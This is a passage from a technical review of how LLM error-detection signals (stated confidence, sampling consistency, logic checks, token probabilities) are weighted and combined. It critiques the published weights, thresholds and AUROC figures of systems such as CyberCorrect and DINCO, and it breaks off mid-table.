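| Data set | Self-reflection alone | Contradiction among ordinary samples alone | Both, plus exact match | Full rule, with step-by-step samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.831 | 0.660 | 0.837 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP | 0.839 | 0.671 | 0.882 | 0.927 |
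| CSQA | 0.506 | 0.583 | 0.665 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.792 | 0.817 |

The full rule beats each of its parts, but Chen and Mueller did not test it with only self-reflection removed, so we don't know how much self-reflection contributes at its weight of 0.3. The indirect evidence is mixed. On GSM8K, self-reflection alone did almost as well as the combination with ordinary samples, but on CSQA it was no better than guessing. With an older model, Text-Davinci-003, self-reflection was close to guessing on GSM8K too (AUROC 0.521), yet the full rule reached 0.867. The rule gave self-reflection the same weight in all these tests, although its AUROC alone ranged from 0.51 to 0.84.

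On GSM8K, much of the improvement came from asking for step-by-step explanations in the five samples. The prompt for the original answer didn't ask for them, and only 47% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's original answers were right. Models tend to do better at arithmetic when they write out the steps, so the consistency score O partly compares the original answer with five that are likely to be more accurate.

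The method of comparing answers also mattered. On CSQA, simple word overlap gave an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.769 for the full rule. Doubling the number of samples raised the full rule's AUROC only to 0.802.

Chen and Mueller set no threshold. They suggest that a system could respond to low confidence by asking a person, trying another model or replying "I don't know". In one experiment, they generated five candidate answers and kept the one with the highest confidence. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 47% to 69%, at ten times the computation, while on CSQA it rose by only half a percentage point. They compared this method with a single answer, not with a majority vote over the step-by-step samples, so the gain on GSM8K may not be due to the confidence score.

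In another experiment, GPT-4 judged trivia answers, and 84% of its verdicts were right. Chen and Mueller report an accuracy of 1.0 after dropping the 20% of verdicts with the lowest confidence. If that means every remaining verdict was right, all of the roughly 82 mistakes in a set of 500 were among the 100 dropped verdicts. The confidence ranking would then have an AUROC above 0.95, far better than the rule achieved on trivia answers in the main comparison.

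### CyberCorrect

Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, published a complete trigger for reasoning problems, with weights, a threshold and an action. The error score is

s = 0.40·d + 0.35·u + 0.25·v

The model solves the problem five times, and d is the share of solutions whose final answer differs from the most common one. The model also rates its confidence in each step from 0 to 100, and u is 1 minus the lowest rating divided by 100, so a lowest rating of 35 gives a u of 0.65. The model then checks whether each step follows from the one before, and v is 1 if any step fails and 0 otherwise.

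When s exceeds 0.3, the system uses the strongest signal to identify the error's type and location. It then sends the model a matching instruction, for example to redo the calculation in a particular step.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, a shop takes 20% off a price and then another 15% off the reduced price. The model adds the discounts and answers 35%, but the total discount is 32%. Three of the five samples agree, the lowest confidence is 35, and the logic check fails. The score is 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 = 0.16 + 0.2275 + 0.25, or about 0.64. The system prompts the model to show the multiplication, and the next answer is right.

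All the other combinations follow from the same arithmetic:

| Samples sharing the most common answer | Contribution of disagreement | If the logic check passes, correction starts when the lowest confidence is | If the logic check fails, correction starts when the lowest confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 | below 14.3 | below 85.7 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.08 | below 37.1 | anything |
| 3 of 5 | 0.16 | below 60 | anything |
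| 2 of 5 | 0.24 | below 82.9 | anything |
| None agree | 0.32 | anything | anything |

A failed logic check contributes 0.25 and cannot start a correction alone, but one dissenting sample raises the total to 0.33, which is enough. Disagreement has the largest weight, but it can start a correction alone only if all five answers differ. Stated doubt can do so only if the model's confidence rating for some step is below about 14 out of 100, which would be very unusual.

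These limits depend on the question format. Wu and colleagues also tested CyberCorrect on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions. Five yes/no answers cannot split more evenly than three to two, so disagreement contributes at most 0.16. On these questions, disagreement has the smallest range of the three detectors despite having the largest weight.

A higher threshold, 0.7, determines whether the model rewrites everything from the faulty step onwards or makes a small edit. No two detectors can reach it together, because the combined score is at most 0.67 without a failed logic check, 0.60 without disagreement and 0.57 without stated doubt. The system will therefore never trigger a full rewrite when the model gives the same wrong answer five times.

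### Nominal weight and actual influence

Suppose a model never rates any step below 95. Stated doubt then adds at most 0.0175 to any CyberCorrect score. The other two detectors can produce sums of 0.24, 0.25 and 0.32, but none close enough below the 0.3 threshold for this addition to push it over. Stated confidence therefore doesn't affect any decision, despite its nominal weight of 0.35.

If the lowest rating is always 85, the addition is 0.0525. This is also a constant, so it contains no information about any particular answer, but it has the same effect as lowering the threshold. It raises the score for a failed logic check from 0.25 to 0.3025, which is now enough to start a correction on its own.

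In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026) of Cisco describe PROBE, a system they built to diagnose faults from recordings of Wi-Fi traffic. PROBE's stated confidence in its diagnoses was nearly constant. It clustered between 0.85 and 0.95, however hard the case was, and was exactly 0.95 in 71% of cases. A change in confidence from 0.85 to 0.95 would change a CyberCorrect score by 0.035, less than half the effect of one dissenting sample.

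An example with partly invented numbers shows how far nominal weight and actual influence can diverge. Suppose the lowest stated confidence is 95 for 71% of answers and 85 for the rest, and the logic check fails on 20%. The five samples all agree on half of the answers, while 20% have one dissenting sample, 20% have two and 10% have three. If the three scores vary independently, they contribute to the spread of the CyberCorrect score as follows:

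| Detector | Nominal weight | Standard deviation of its contribution | Share of the variance of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.40 | 0.084 | 40.5% |
| Stated doubt | 0.35 | 0.016 | 1.5% |
| Logic check | 0.25 | 0.100 | 58.0% |

The logic check has the smallest weight but the most influence. Stated doubt can change the decision only when the check fails and all five samples agree, which happens for 10% of the answers in this example.

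Confidence ratings that take only a few distinct values have a similar weakness. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a method in which a model answers the same question many times and each answer's vote counts in proportion to its stated confidence. When all the ratings are equal, this is a majority vote. Compared with a majority vote, the weighting lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points for a model whose ratings fell on a few values and raised it by 1.5 points for a model trained to state higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

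One remedy is to rescale the scores to the same spread before adding them, so that equal weights give each score an equal share in the variation of the sum. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) does this with stated confidence and the ratio of hedging to verification in the model's written reasoning. It subtracts the average from each score, divides by the standard deviation and adds the results with equal weight.

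Equal influence is only desirable if the scores are about equally informative. If the confidence ratings were 95 for 71% of answers and 85 for the rest, standardising would put the two ratings 2.2 standard deviations apart, even if the lower one had nothing to do with errors. By the formulas in the theory section, a score's weight should depend on how well it separates wrong answers from right ones, which its spread does not measure. *SELFDOUBT* also takes the averages and standard deviations from a whole run of answers. A live trigger has to judge each answer as it arrives, so it would need values from earlier traffic.

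### How much the vote adds in CyberCorrect

Wu and colleagues tested CyberCorrect on 440 tasks, divided equally among mathematics, logic, commonsense and multi-step reasoning. GPT-4 wrote the tasks and planted one error (an arithmetic slip, a gap in the logic or a false premise) in each of 360 of them. The other 80 had no planted error. Two people checked the labels. GPT-4 also solved the tasks and corrected its own answers.

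Accuracy was 58.4% without correction, 67.5% with a majority vote over five samples and 79.8% with CyberCorrect. The best competing method was Chain-of-Verification, in which the model breaks its claims into smaller questions and checks each one. It reached 73.6%. CyberCorrect's lead of 6.2 points is about 27 tasks and roughly twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the benchmark suits CyberCorrect, because the three kinds of error planted in it are the three for which CyberCorrect has repair instructions.

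CyberCorrect scored 3.2 points higher than Chain-of-Verification on each of two public benchmarks of 500 questions. It scored 59.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 81.4% on StrategyQA. If the two methods' errors were independent, these leads would be 1.0 and 1.3 standard errors. The comparison does not include a majority vote.

CyberCorrect's better accuracy does not show that the weighted vote was responsible, because the system also has targeted instructions, a stopping rule and the ability to return to an earlier version. Wu and colleagues found the weights by trying combinations on 10% of the benchmark, and report that accuracy varied by less than 1.2 percentage points across them. But that 10% is only 44 tasks, so each task is worth 2.3 points. If the reported variation comes from one run of each combination on those tasks, every combination must have scored the same, so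 the search gave no reason to prefer weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

Some of the other results can't come from a single run either. CyberCorrect's reported accuracy on the 110 commonsense tasks is 78.6%, but 86 correct answers would give 78.2% and 87 would give 79.1%. Averaging over several runs could explain both discrepancies, though Wu and colleagues mention no repeated runs.

Wu and colleagues also report that removing stated confidence lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, to 76.3%. This is hard to reconcile with weights that barely matter, unless the search never tried a small weight for stated confidence. The threshold could also explain the drop. If the other weights stayed at 0.40 and 0.25 and the threshold at 0.3, the trigger would have become much stricter, because a correction could start only if the logic check failed and at least one sample differed from the rest, or if all five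 samples differed from one another. With all three detectors in place, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, so the 3.5-point loss could come from the stricter trigger rather than from losing information in the confidence ratings. They do not state whether they adjusted the weights or the threshold after the removal.

CyberCorrect-Lite, a version that uses less compute, relies only on disagreement among samples and allows two rounds of correction. It scored 77.9%, while the full detector, also limited to two rounds, scored 78.2%, a difference of about one task out of 440. On these figures, adding stated confidence and the logic check to sampling consistency improved accuracy by almost nothing. A third round raised the full detector's accuracy by 1.6 points.

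CyberCorrect-Lite must use a different weight or threshold, because at a weight of 0.40, disagreement would start a correction only if all five answers differed. At full weight, two dissenting answers are enough. An easier trigger may be why CyberCorrect-Lite did better than the version without stated confidence, even though that version kept the logic check and a third round. Removing a detector without resetting the threshold also changes how easily a correction starts, so the comparison cannot isolate the detector's value.

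The false-positive rate on clean tasks was 8.8%, which matches 7 of the 80. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%. Wu and colleagues don't report the trigger's recall, so a designer can't weigh the share of errors it catches against its false alarms.

The other results imply that CyberCorrect spoiled more right answers than the 8.8% its trigger is said to flag. It started with 58.4% of answers right and fixed 68.7% of the wrong ones, which would have brought accuracy to 87.0% if it had spoiled nothing. Final accuracy was 79.8%, so it must have turned about 32 of the 257 right answers, or 12%, into wrong ones. Either the trigger flagged right answers more often on tasks with planted errors, or the system sometimes made corrections without being triggered. The published pseudo-code supports the second explanation, since it issues a first correction for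 every task without comparing the score with 0.3.

The same calculation for Chain-of-Verification gives about 40 right answers made wrong, so CyberCorrect spoiled about a fifth fewer. Wu and colleagues claim a 41% reduction in overshoot, which they count whenever the error score rises by more than 0.1 after a correction. That score reflects how the detectors rated the new version, so the overshoot rate can differ from how often a right answer became wrong.

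### Other published weights

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a rule that uses no self-report. Its error score is

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

and the system withholds the answer when S exceeds 0.55. A is the share of three samples that give the majority answer. P measures how similar in meaning the answer remains when the question is reworded. C is the share of the answer's content words that also appear in a supplied document, and it is 0 if there is no document.

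The signals have equal weights but different ranges. With three samples, A cannot fall below 1/3, so disagreement adds at most 0.22 to the error score. P and C can each add up to 0.33, so no signal can reach 0.55 alone.

Without a document, C adds 0.33 to every score. The other two signals then need to add only 0.22, and three different answers add that much even if P adds nothing. With a document that contains every content word of the answer, C adds nothing. The score can then barely exceed 0.55, and only if all three samples differ and the reworded question produces an answer with almost no similarity in meaning. The formula is therefore fairly sensitive for questions without a document but almost inactive for answers built from a document's own words, so an answer that swaps two dates from the document would usually not trigger an intervention.

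| Rule | Weights | How its authors set the weights | Threshold and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Mueller | Contradiction 0.56, exact match 0.14, self-reflection 0.30 | Fixed, with no reason given for the values | No set threshold; keep the best candidate, ask a person, try another model or decline to answer |
| Wu and colleagues | Disagreement 0.40, stated doubt 0.35, logic check 0.25 | Search on 10% of their benchmark | Error score above 0.30; targeted correction |
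| *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* | Agreement, stability under rewording and word overlap with a document, 1/3 each | Equal | Error score above 0.55; withhold the answer |
| *SELFDOUBT* | Hedging ratio and stated confidence, equal after standardising | Equal | The formula gives a score only |

Of these four rules, only Chen and Mueller's gives the smallest weight to the model's opinion of its own answer, and only if sampling consistency is counted as a single term (0.3 for self-report, 0.7 for consistency). Once the brackets are multiplied out, exact match has a smaller weight than self-report. The rule's self-reflection questions also resemble a verifier. CyberCorrect weights self-report slightly below disagreement among samples and above the logic check, and *SELFDOUBT* weights it the same as its other score.

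Designers who distrust a model's self-reported confidence may prefer to leave it out, as Henry and colleagues did after seeing the same value, 0.95, in most cases. PROBE decides when to send a diagnosis to a person based on how valid the cited evidence is, how stable the diagnosis is across runs and how much different models agree.

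## Measurements of self-reported confidence

Weak discrimination is a better reason than overconfidence to give self-reported confidence a small weight. Discrimination is weak when a model's stated confidence is about the same whether its answer is right or wrong, and rescaling the numbers can't correct that. Designers often choose a small weight because language models are overconfident, but this is a poor reason on its own, since they can correct overconfidence by rescaling.

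### Overconfidence and weak discrimination

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right (the counts are invented):

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| A | 90% | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| B | 70% | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| B | 50% | 30 | 20 | 60% |

Model A is badly overconfident. Its ratings average 95%, but only 60% of its answers are right, and its ECE is 0.35. Its lower rating, 90%, is still a strong warning of error, and its AUROC is 0.79. After grading some answers, a designer can replace 99% with 83% and 90% with 25%, which calibrates the ratings without changing how they rank the answers.

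Model B does much better on ECE, the usual measure of calibration, scoring only 0.10, and its average rating equals its accuracy. However, its answers are equally likely to be right at either rating, so its AUROC is 0.5. Rescaling turns both ratings into 60%, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a trigger separate right answers from wrong ones.

Model A's overconfidence is a reason to give its raw ratings a larger weight in a weighted sum. The raw error scores, 0.01 and 0.10, differ by 0.09, while the rescaled ones differ by 0.58, so the raw scores would need about 6.5 times the weight to have the same influence.

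*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a real forecasting model that resembles Model A. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated a confidence of 93%, and only 44% of the time when it stated 75%. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states, was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093 for the stated confidence. Yet the two ranked the forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. Giving the stated confidence a low weight because of its poor calibration would therefore have wasted a useful signal. On questions from one outside news source, though, the AUROC of the stated confidence fell to 0.587, so a designer can't assume that good discrimination will carry over to new material.

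### How well stated confidence ranks answers

Several studies have compared stated confidence with other detectors on the same answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) was a preregistered test of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Li and colleagues included stated confidence among the 16 detectors in OpenHalDet. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested GPT-4o and three open models on multiple-choice questions. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models.

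| Study | Model and task | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioli | Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 0.554 | Token entropy 0.701, best probe 0.837 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, average over all tasks | 0.580 | Three consistency detectors, 0.679 to 0.693 |
| Kumaran | GPT-4o and three open models, multiple choice | 0.51 to 0.68 | Token probabilities, 0.62 to 0.80 |
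| Wang and Stengel-Eskin | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.632 | Consistency 0.750, probability of the answer 0.800 |
| Wang and Stengel-Eskin | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.566 | Consistency 0.748, probability of the answer 0.773 |

Gemma 3 4B answered 57.2% of 1,000 trivia questions correctly, but 97.7% of its confidence ratings were at or near the maximum. A threshold just below those ratings would flag only the other 23 answers, so it could catch at most 23 of the 428 errors (about 5%). If all the ratings at or near the maximum had been identical, the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.53, so they presumably included more than one value. Cacioli also cites earlier tests in which instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum ratings more than 90% of the time.

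The same study lists an AUROC of 0.999 for self-consistency, but its self-consistency score is the number of correct answers among ten samples, which cannot be computed without the answer key. A detector in use can only count how many samples agree, so this result does not show that self-consistency could replace the other detectors.

Larger models' confidence ratings can also cluster at the top of the scale. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on one set of multiple-choice questions, more than 98% of the ratings were 100.

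The results in OpenHalDet depend heavily on the task. On Llama-3.2-3B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.63 for question answering but only 0.50 for tool use and 0.51 for summaries, scientific reasoning and multilingual questions. Across four models and eight kinds of task, stated confidence beat all three consistency detectors in only two of the 32 combinations. These were tool use with Qwen3-8B and question answering with Qwen3-14B, where its AUROC was 0.644 and that of the best consistency detector was 0.629.

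The lowest of these figures may be slightly too high. More than a dozen AUROCs in the benchmark's main results lie between 0.50 and 0.51 and none lies below 0.50, although some should have fallen below it by chance. Li and colleagues may have reversed scores that ranked answers the wrong way round, which a designer can't do without labelled examples.

### What it adds to other scores

A weak detector can improve a weighted sum if it contains information that the others lack. Kumaran tested this by removing the part of each stated rating that token probabilities could predict, then ranking answers by the remainder. The median AUROC of the remainder was 0.49, no better than guessing. When he instead removed the part of the token probabilities that the stated ratings could predict, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.69. In a regression that used all the scores to predict correctness, the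 median unique contribution of the stated ratings was about 2%.

In a later step, the model saw its own answer and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". The remainder did, however, predict this choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Over all the tests, stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. A high rating therefore partly reflects the model's tendency to keep its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

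These results support giving self-reported confidence a very small weight in a system that already has token probabilities. They are weaker evidence for doing so in a system without them, because they compare self-reported confidence with token probabilities and not with sampling consistency. Multiple-choice questions also favour token probabilities, since the whole answer is a single letter.

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured hedged wording instead of stated numbers. A second model rated the doubt in several sampled answers, so that "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" would score higher than "Bournemouth". The study then used logistic regression to combine the hedging score with semantic entropy, a measure of consistency between answers, for three models on three sets of open questions. The combination had a higher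 AUROC than semantic entropy alone in all nine cases, by 0.005 to 0.22 (median 0.045). Hedging alone beat semantic entropy in five cases.

Some of that gain may come from detecting refusals, which Ji and colleagues put in a separate class from hallucinations. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, 43% of Llama's answers were refusals. A trigger that already detects refusals might gain less from this detector. The detector also takes more computation than asking for a number, because it needs several answers and a second model to process them.

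### When the model judges other answers

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (October 2026) tested six newer models as judges on 9,852 items covering five kinds of hallucination. Each judge decided whether a response contained a particular kind. Five of the judges were decision models, which choose between fixed labels and return a probability for each. The sixth, OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-6-sol, wrote its own probability estimates.

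All six judged responses written by other systems or people. Their confidence was in their own verdicts, so a designer can use the study to decide how far to trust a verifier's confidence. It is only indirect evidence about how well a model rates its own answers.

The decision models' confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an average AUROC between 0.67 and 0.73. For four of them, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points. The two GPT-6 models were the most overconfident, with gaps of 18 points for the remaining decision model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, and 16 points for gpt-6-sol.

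gpt-6-sol gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. This sounds damning, but the remaining 12% of verdicts contained 31% of the errors. A verdict below 0.9 was therefore roughly three times as likely to be wrong as one above it. A designer who ignored gpt-6-sol's confidence because of the high ratings would lose that warning.

Rescaling would correct these ratings only if the kind of task were known. Among the decision models, the data set accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for 15%, so a correction fitted to one kind of hallucination could be wrong for another. Discrimination also varied, with an average AUROC of 0.75 for fabricated facts and 0.64 for violated instructions.

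Self-reported confidence that only moderately separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones can still be enough to decide when to consult a second model. Liu and colleagues had the strongest decision model judge each item, then passed the items it was least confident about to another model. On three of the five kinds of hallucination, this raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hallucinated and clean items, by 1.9 to 3.3 points over the strongest model alone.

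### Why stated confidence is often poor

Researchers often attribute high stated confidence to training that rewards confident wording. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which stated confidence rose after instruction tuning and after training on people's preferences between replies. Their own figures fit this account. Average stated confidence was 88% for an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and between 19% and 52% for the base version, depending on the test. But comparing two finished models can't show which part of the training raised the numbers.

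Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct, but did not test preference training. The registered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so almost every example taught the model to state a high number. After training, 98.4% of its ratings were at the maximum, and the AUROC had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509. A control model trained on shuffled ratings had an AUROC of 0.501.

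A second proposed cause is that models round to the same few numbers, which leaves many answers tied. In PROBE, the Wi-Fi diagnosis system, ratings of 0.95 alone left at least half of all pairs of diagnoses tied. Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because ties remained when Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked Qwen3-8B whether its answers were correct and used the probability of "Yes" instead of a written number. About a third of the pairs were still tied because so many probabilities had reached the maximum.

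The form of the question also affects the ratings. Gemma 4 31B, which rated almost everything 100 on the numerical scale, gave more varied ratings when Kumaran offered ten labelled levels of confidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suspect that putting a claim in the prompt makes a model more likely to accept it, especially if the model has little information about the subject. They had Qwen3-8B separately rate up to ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The ratings for a question tended to have a higher total when the model's own answer was wrong. That correlation fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the questions the model got wrong may have had more plausible alternatives.

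Miao and Ungar found that asking for an answer and a confidence rating together can make the rating less reliable. They looked for directions in the model's hidden states, which are patterns of activity that grow stronger as its accuracy or its stated confidence rises. When the model rated its chance of answering a question without solving it, the two directions had a cosine similarity of up to +0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so higher confidence went with signs of lower accuracy. Cacioli and, in the comparison above, Wang and Stengel-Eskin used prompts that asked for both together, which may have lowered their AUROCs. Asking separately does not fully solve the problem, since Kumaran did so and still found AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.68.

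The most ambitious explanation is that a model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict accuracy and another to predict stated confidence, and found that the probes' weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. This evidence is correlational. It is also weaker than it sounds, because hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and even unrelated directions in such a space are usually close to perpendicular. Two probes with perpendicular weights can also produce correlated scores if the hidden states' components along those two directions vary together.

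Kumaran also used probes on Gemma 4. Just after the model answered, a probe predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the model would later keep its answer. The best probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

Other experiments changed the models' internal states. Miao and Ungar added a confidence direction to Llama's hidden states as it rated mathematics problems. Its average stated confidence moved from 45% to as high as 86% or as low as 18%, depending on the strength and sign of the added direction. Kumaran made a similar change in Gemma 4 and altered its choice between answering and replying "I don't know". Ji and colleagues used the same method to make three models hedge more or hedge less. These interventions show that the directions influence what the models express, but not that they cause the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy.

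In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for the source of the inflated confidence ratings. They took wrong answers that a model had rated highly and replaced each with the right answer, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They then focused on the cases where this sharply lowered the rating and traced which parts of the network were responsible. Replacing the activity of the ten most important components with an average value cut the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.570 to 0.018 on PopQA.

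That is a large improvement in calibration, but a model could achieve it by stating its average accuracy for every answer. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, helps show whether this happened, because it falls both when ratings are better calibrated and when they better separate right answers from wrong ones. Strengthening the intervention on Llama improved its ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Its ratings probably became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as calibration improved, so these results don't justify a larger weight.

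Interventions can also test whether a model can report on its internal state. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the computation in eight open models and asked each whether anything had changed. None did better than chance, although a probe could detect the change with 96% and 75% accuracy in the two models tested. One model always gave the same reply, but its confidence in that reply separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.647. Detecting such a change differs from recognising a wrong answer, but the experiment shows that a model can contain information that is missing from its reply.

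### The case for more weight

Self-reported confidence takes little compute to obtain, works through any interface, and could catch a false answer that the model repeats every time. Better ways of eliciting it can also change how much weight it should get in the vote.

Error detectors can use the model's token probabilities instead of its written confidence number. OpenHalDet includes a detector that asks the model whether its answer is true and takes the probability of "False" as the error score. It had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in 27 of the 32 combinations of model and task. On question answering with Qwen3-8B, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.62 for stated confidence and 0.63 for the best consistency detector. But it did worse than stated confidence on answers based on retrieved documents with both Qwen3 models, and it requires access to token probabilities.

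DINCO, a method by Wang and Stengel-Eskin, corrects for a model's tendency to accept any claim. The model generates distractors, plausible alternatives to its answer, and rates each separately. DINCO then divides the original answer's rating by the sum of all the ratings, or leaves it unchanged if the sum is below 1.

Suppose the model from the treaty example gives its answer, 1887, a confidence of 0.9 and gives the alternatives 1878 and 1891 confidences of 0.8 and 0.4, although only one year can be right. The total is 2.1, so the corrected confidence is 0.9/2.1, or 0.43. If the model had given each alternative only 0.05, the total would have been 1.0 and the confidence would have stayed at 0.9. DINCO uses a natural language inference model to reduce the weight of alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the answer. It then averages the corrected confidence with sampling consistency,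 with equal weight on each.

The AUROCs were:

| Method | Qwen3-8B, trivia | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.817 | 0.644 | 0.617 |
| Sampling consistency, 10 samples | 0.785 | 0.750 | 0.748 |
| Rating corrected with distractors | 0.853 | 0.729 | 0.662 |
| DINCO | 0.879 | 0.786 | 0.762 |
| DINCO with written numbers and no token probabilities | Not given | 0.605 | 0.697 |

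With token probabilities, the average outperformed both of its components on all three models. On the trivia questions, DINCO with five samples and five distractors also outperformed sampling consistency with 100 samples, so the ratings contributed something that more sampling could not. This indirectly supports the claim that self-report can catch errors that a model repeats in every sample, since taking more samples does not expose them.

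Without token probabilities, the same equal weights made the ranking of answers worse. On GPT-4.1, the corrected rating alone had an AUROC of 0.607, and averaging it with consistency, as DINCO does, gave 0.605, compared with 0.750 for ten-sample consistency alone. DINCO used only five samples, but that is unlikely to explain most of the loss. DINCO had a better ECE than consistency (0.161 against 0.220), so a designer who compared only calibration would have chosen it despite its much worse ranking of answers.

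Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, offer another argument for giving stated confidence more weight. Kumaran tested four of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Token probabilities were available for seven combinations of model and data set, and stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four. One reason is that token probabilities are less useful in these models, because much of the uncertainty is spread over the written steps and the final answer token captures little of it. Stated confidence may therefore warrant a larger share of the weight even if it hasn't improved. It also had the same bias as before. In 15 of 16 tests, it was better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was correct.

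Training can improve the ratings. After the registered experiment failed, Cacioli repeated it with all 2,000 training questions, including the 893 whose most common answer was wrong. The AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for token entropy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark not used in training, it rose from 0.535 to 0.616. The model now rated almost every answer 5% or 95%. Of the answers rated 95%, 77% were right, compared with 22% of those rated 5%.

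The improvement came with a drop in accuracy on the trivia questions, from 57.2% to 49.7%. Interventions would have to make up that loss before the system gained anything. The second experiment was also exploratory, and Cacioli says it needs replication.

### What to measure before setting the weight

A designer can start by measuring the AUROC of self-reported confidence on graded answers from the system's own traffic, with the live system's model and prompt. Small samples are of little use. If 40 of 200 graded answers are wrong, an AUROC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.05, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. With 200 wrong answers out of 1,000, the standard error is about 0.02.

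The designer should also check the standard deviation of the ratings and how often the most common rating occurs, because ratings that barely vary can change few decisions, whatever their weight in the vote.

Even a respectable AUROC and a wide spread don't guarantee that self-report adds anything to the other scores. The following invented counts cover 200 answers:

| Do the samples agree? | Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
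|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | 72 | 8 | 10% |
| Yes | Low | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| No | High | 8 | 12 | 60% |
| No | Low | 32 | 48 | 60% |

Stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.66 here, higher than in most of the measurements above. But it adds no information about whether the answer is right once the designer knows whether the samples agree. Its best weight is therefore zero, as it was for the weaker of the two correlated scores in the theory section. The rows where the samples agree matter most, because consistency can't distinguish between those answers. If low confidence went with more errors in those rows, self-report would be worth including in the weighted vote even if its overall AUROC were lower.

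With more than two detectors, the designer can fit the best combination with and without self-reported confidence and compare the two on held-out answers. Each version needs its own weights and threshold. CyberCorrect's test without stated confidence may not have fitted these separately.

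## Benchmark comparisons of fixed weights and learned combiners

On published benchmarks, tuned weighted averages, logistic regression and random forests rank answers about equally well. In the largest comparison, their average AUROCs run from 0.784 to 0.794, and leaving out a group of detectors lowers performance more than choosing the weakest of the three methods. Equal weights, which need no labels, have been tested far less. In the one study that compares them directly with a learned linear model, they did better on one test and worse on three.

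### How the combiners work

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) compared four combiners in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (UQ stands for uncertainty quantification). Each combiner learns from detector scores for answers labeled right or wrong.

For the weighted average, a search program tries 1,000 sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest AUROC. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so they determine only how much each detector counts.

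Logistic regression chooses the weights that maximize the log-likelihood of the observed labels minus a penalty for large weights. The penalty prevents a small training set from producing extreme weights, and one form of it can set a weight to exactly zero. The weights can also be negative.

A random forest consists of several hundred decision trees. To build each tree, the algorithm takes a random resample of the labelled answers and splits it repeatedly, for example into answers with a consistency score above 0.4 and those below. At each split, the algorithm tests only a few randomly chosen detectors and uses the split that best separates right answers from wrong ones. The forest's error score for a new answer is the share of wrong answers in the group where it lands, averaged over all trees.

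Gradient boosting also uses trees, but grows them one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the previous ones. It adds a small fraction of each tree's output to the running total.

Trees can express interactions that a sum cannot. Suppose that consistency deserves trust only when the verifier also accepts the answer (the counts are invented):

| Do the samples agree? | Verifier | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
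|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Accepts | 570 | 30 | 5% |
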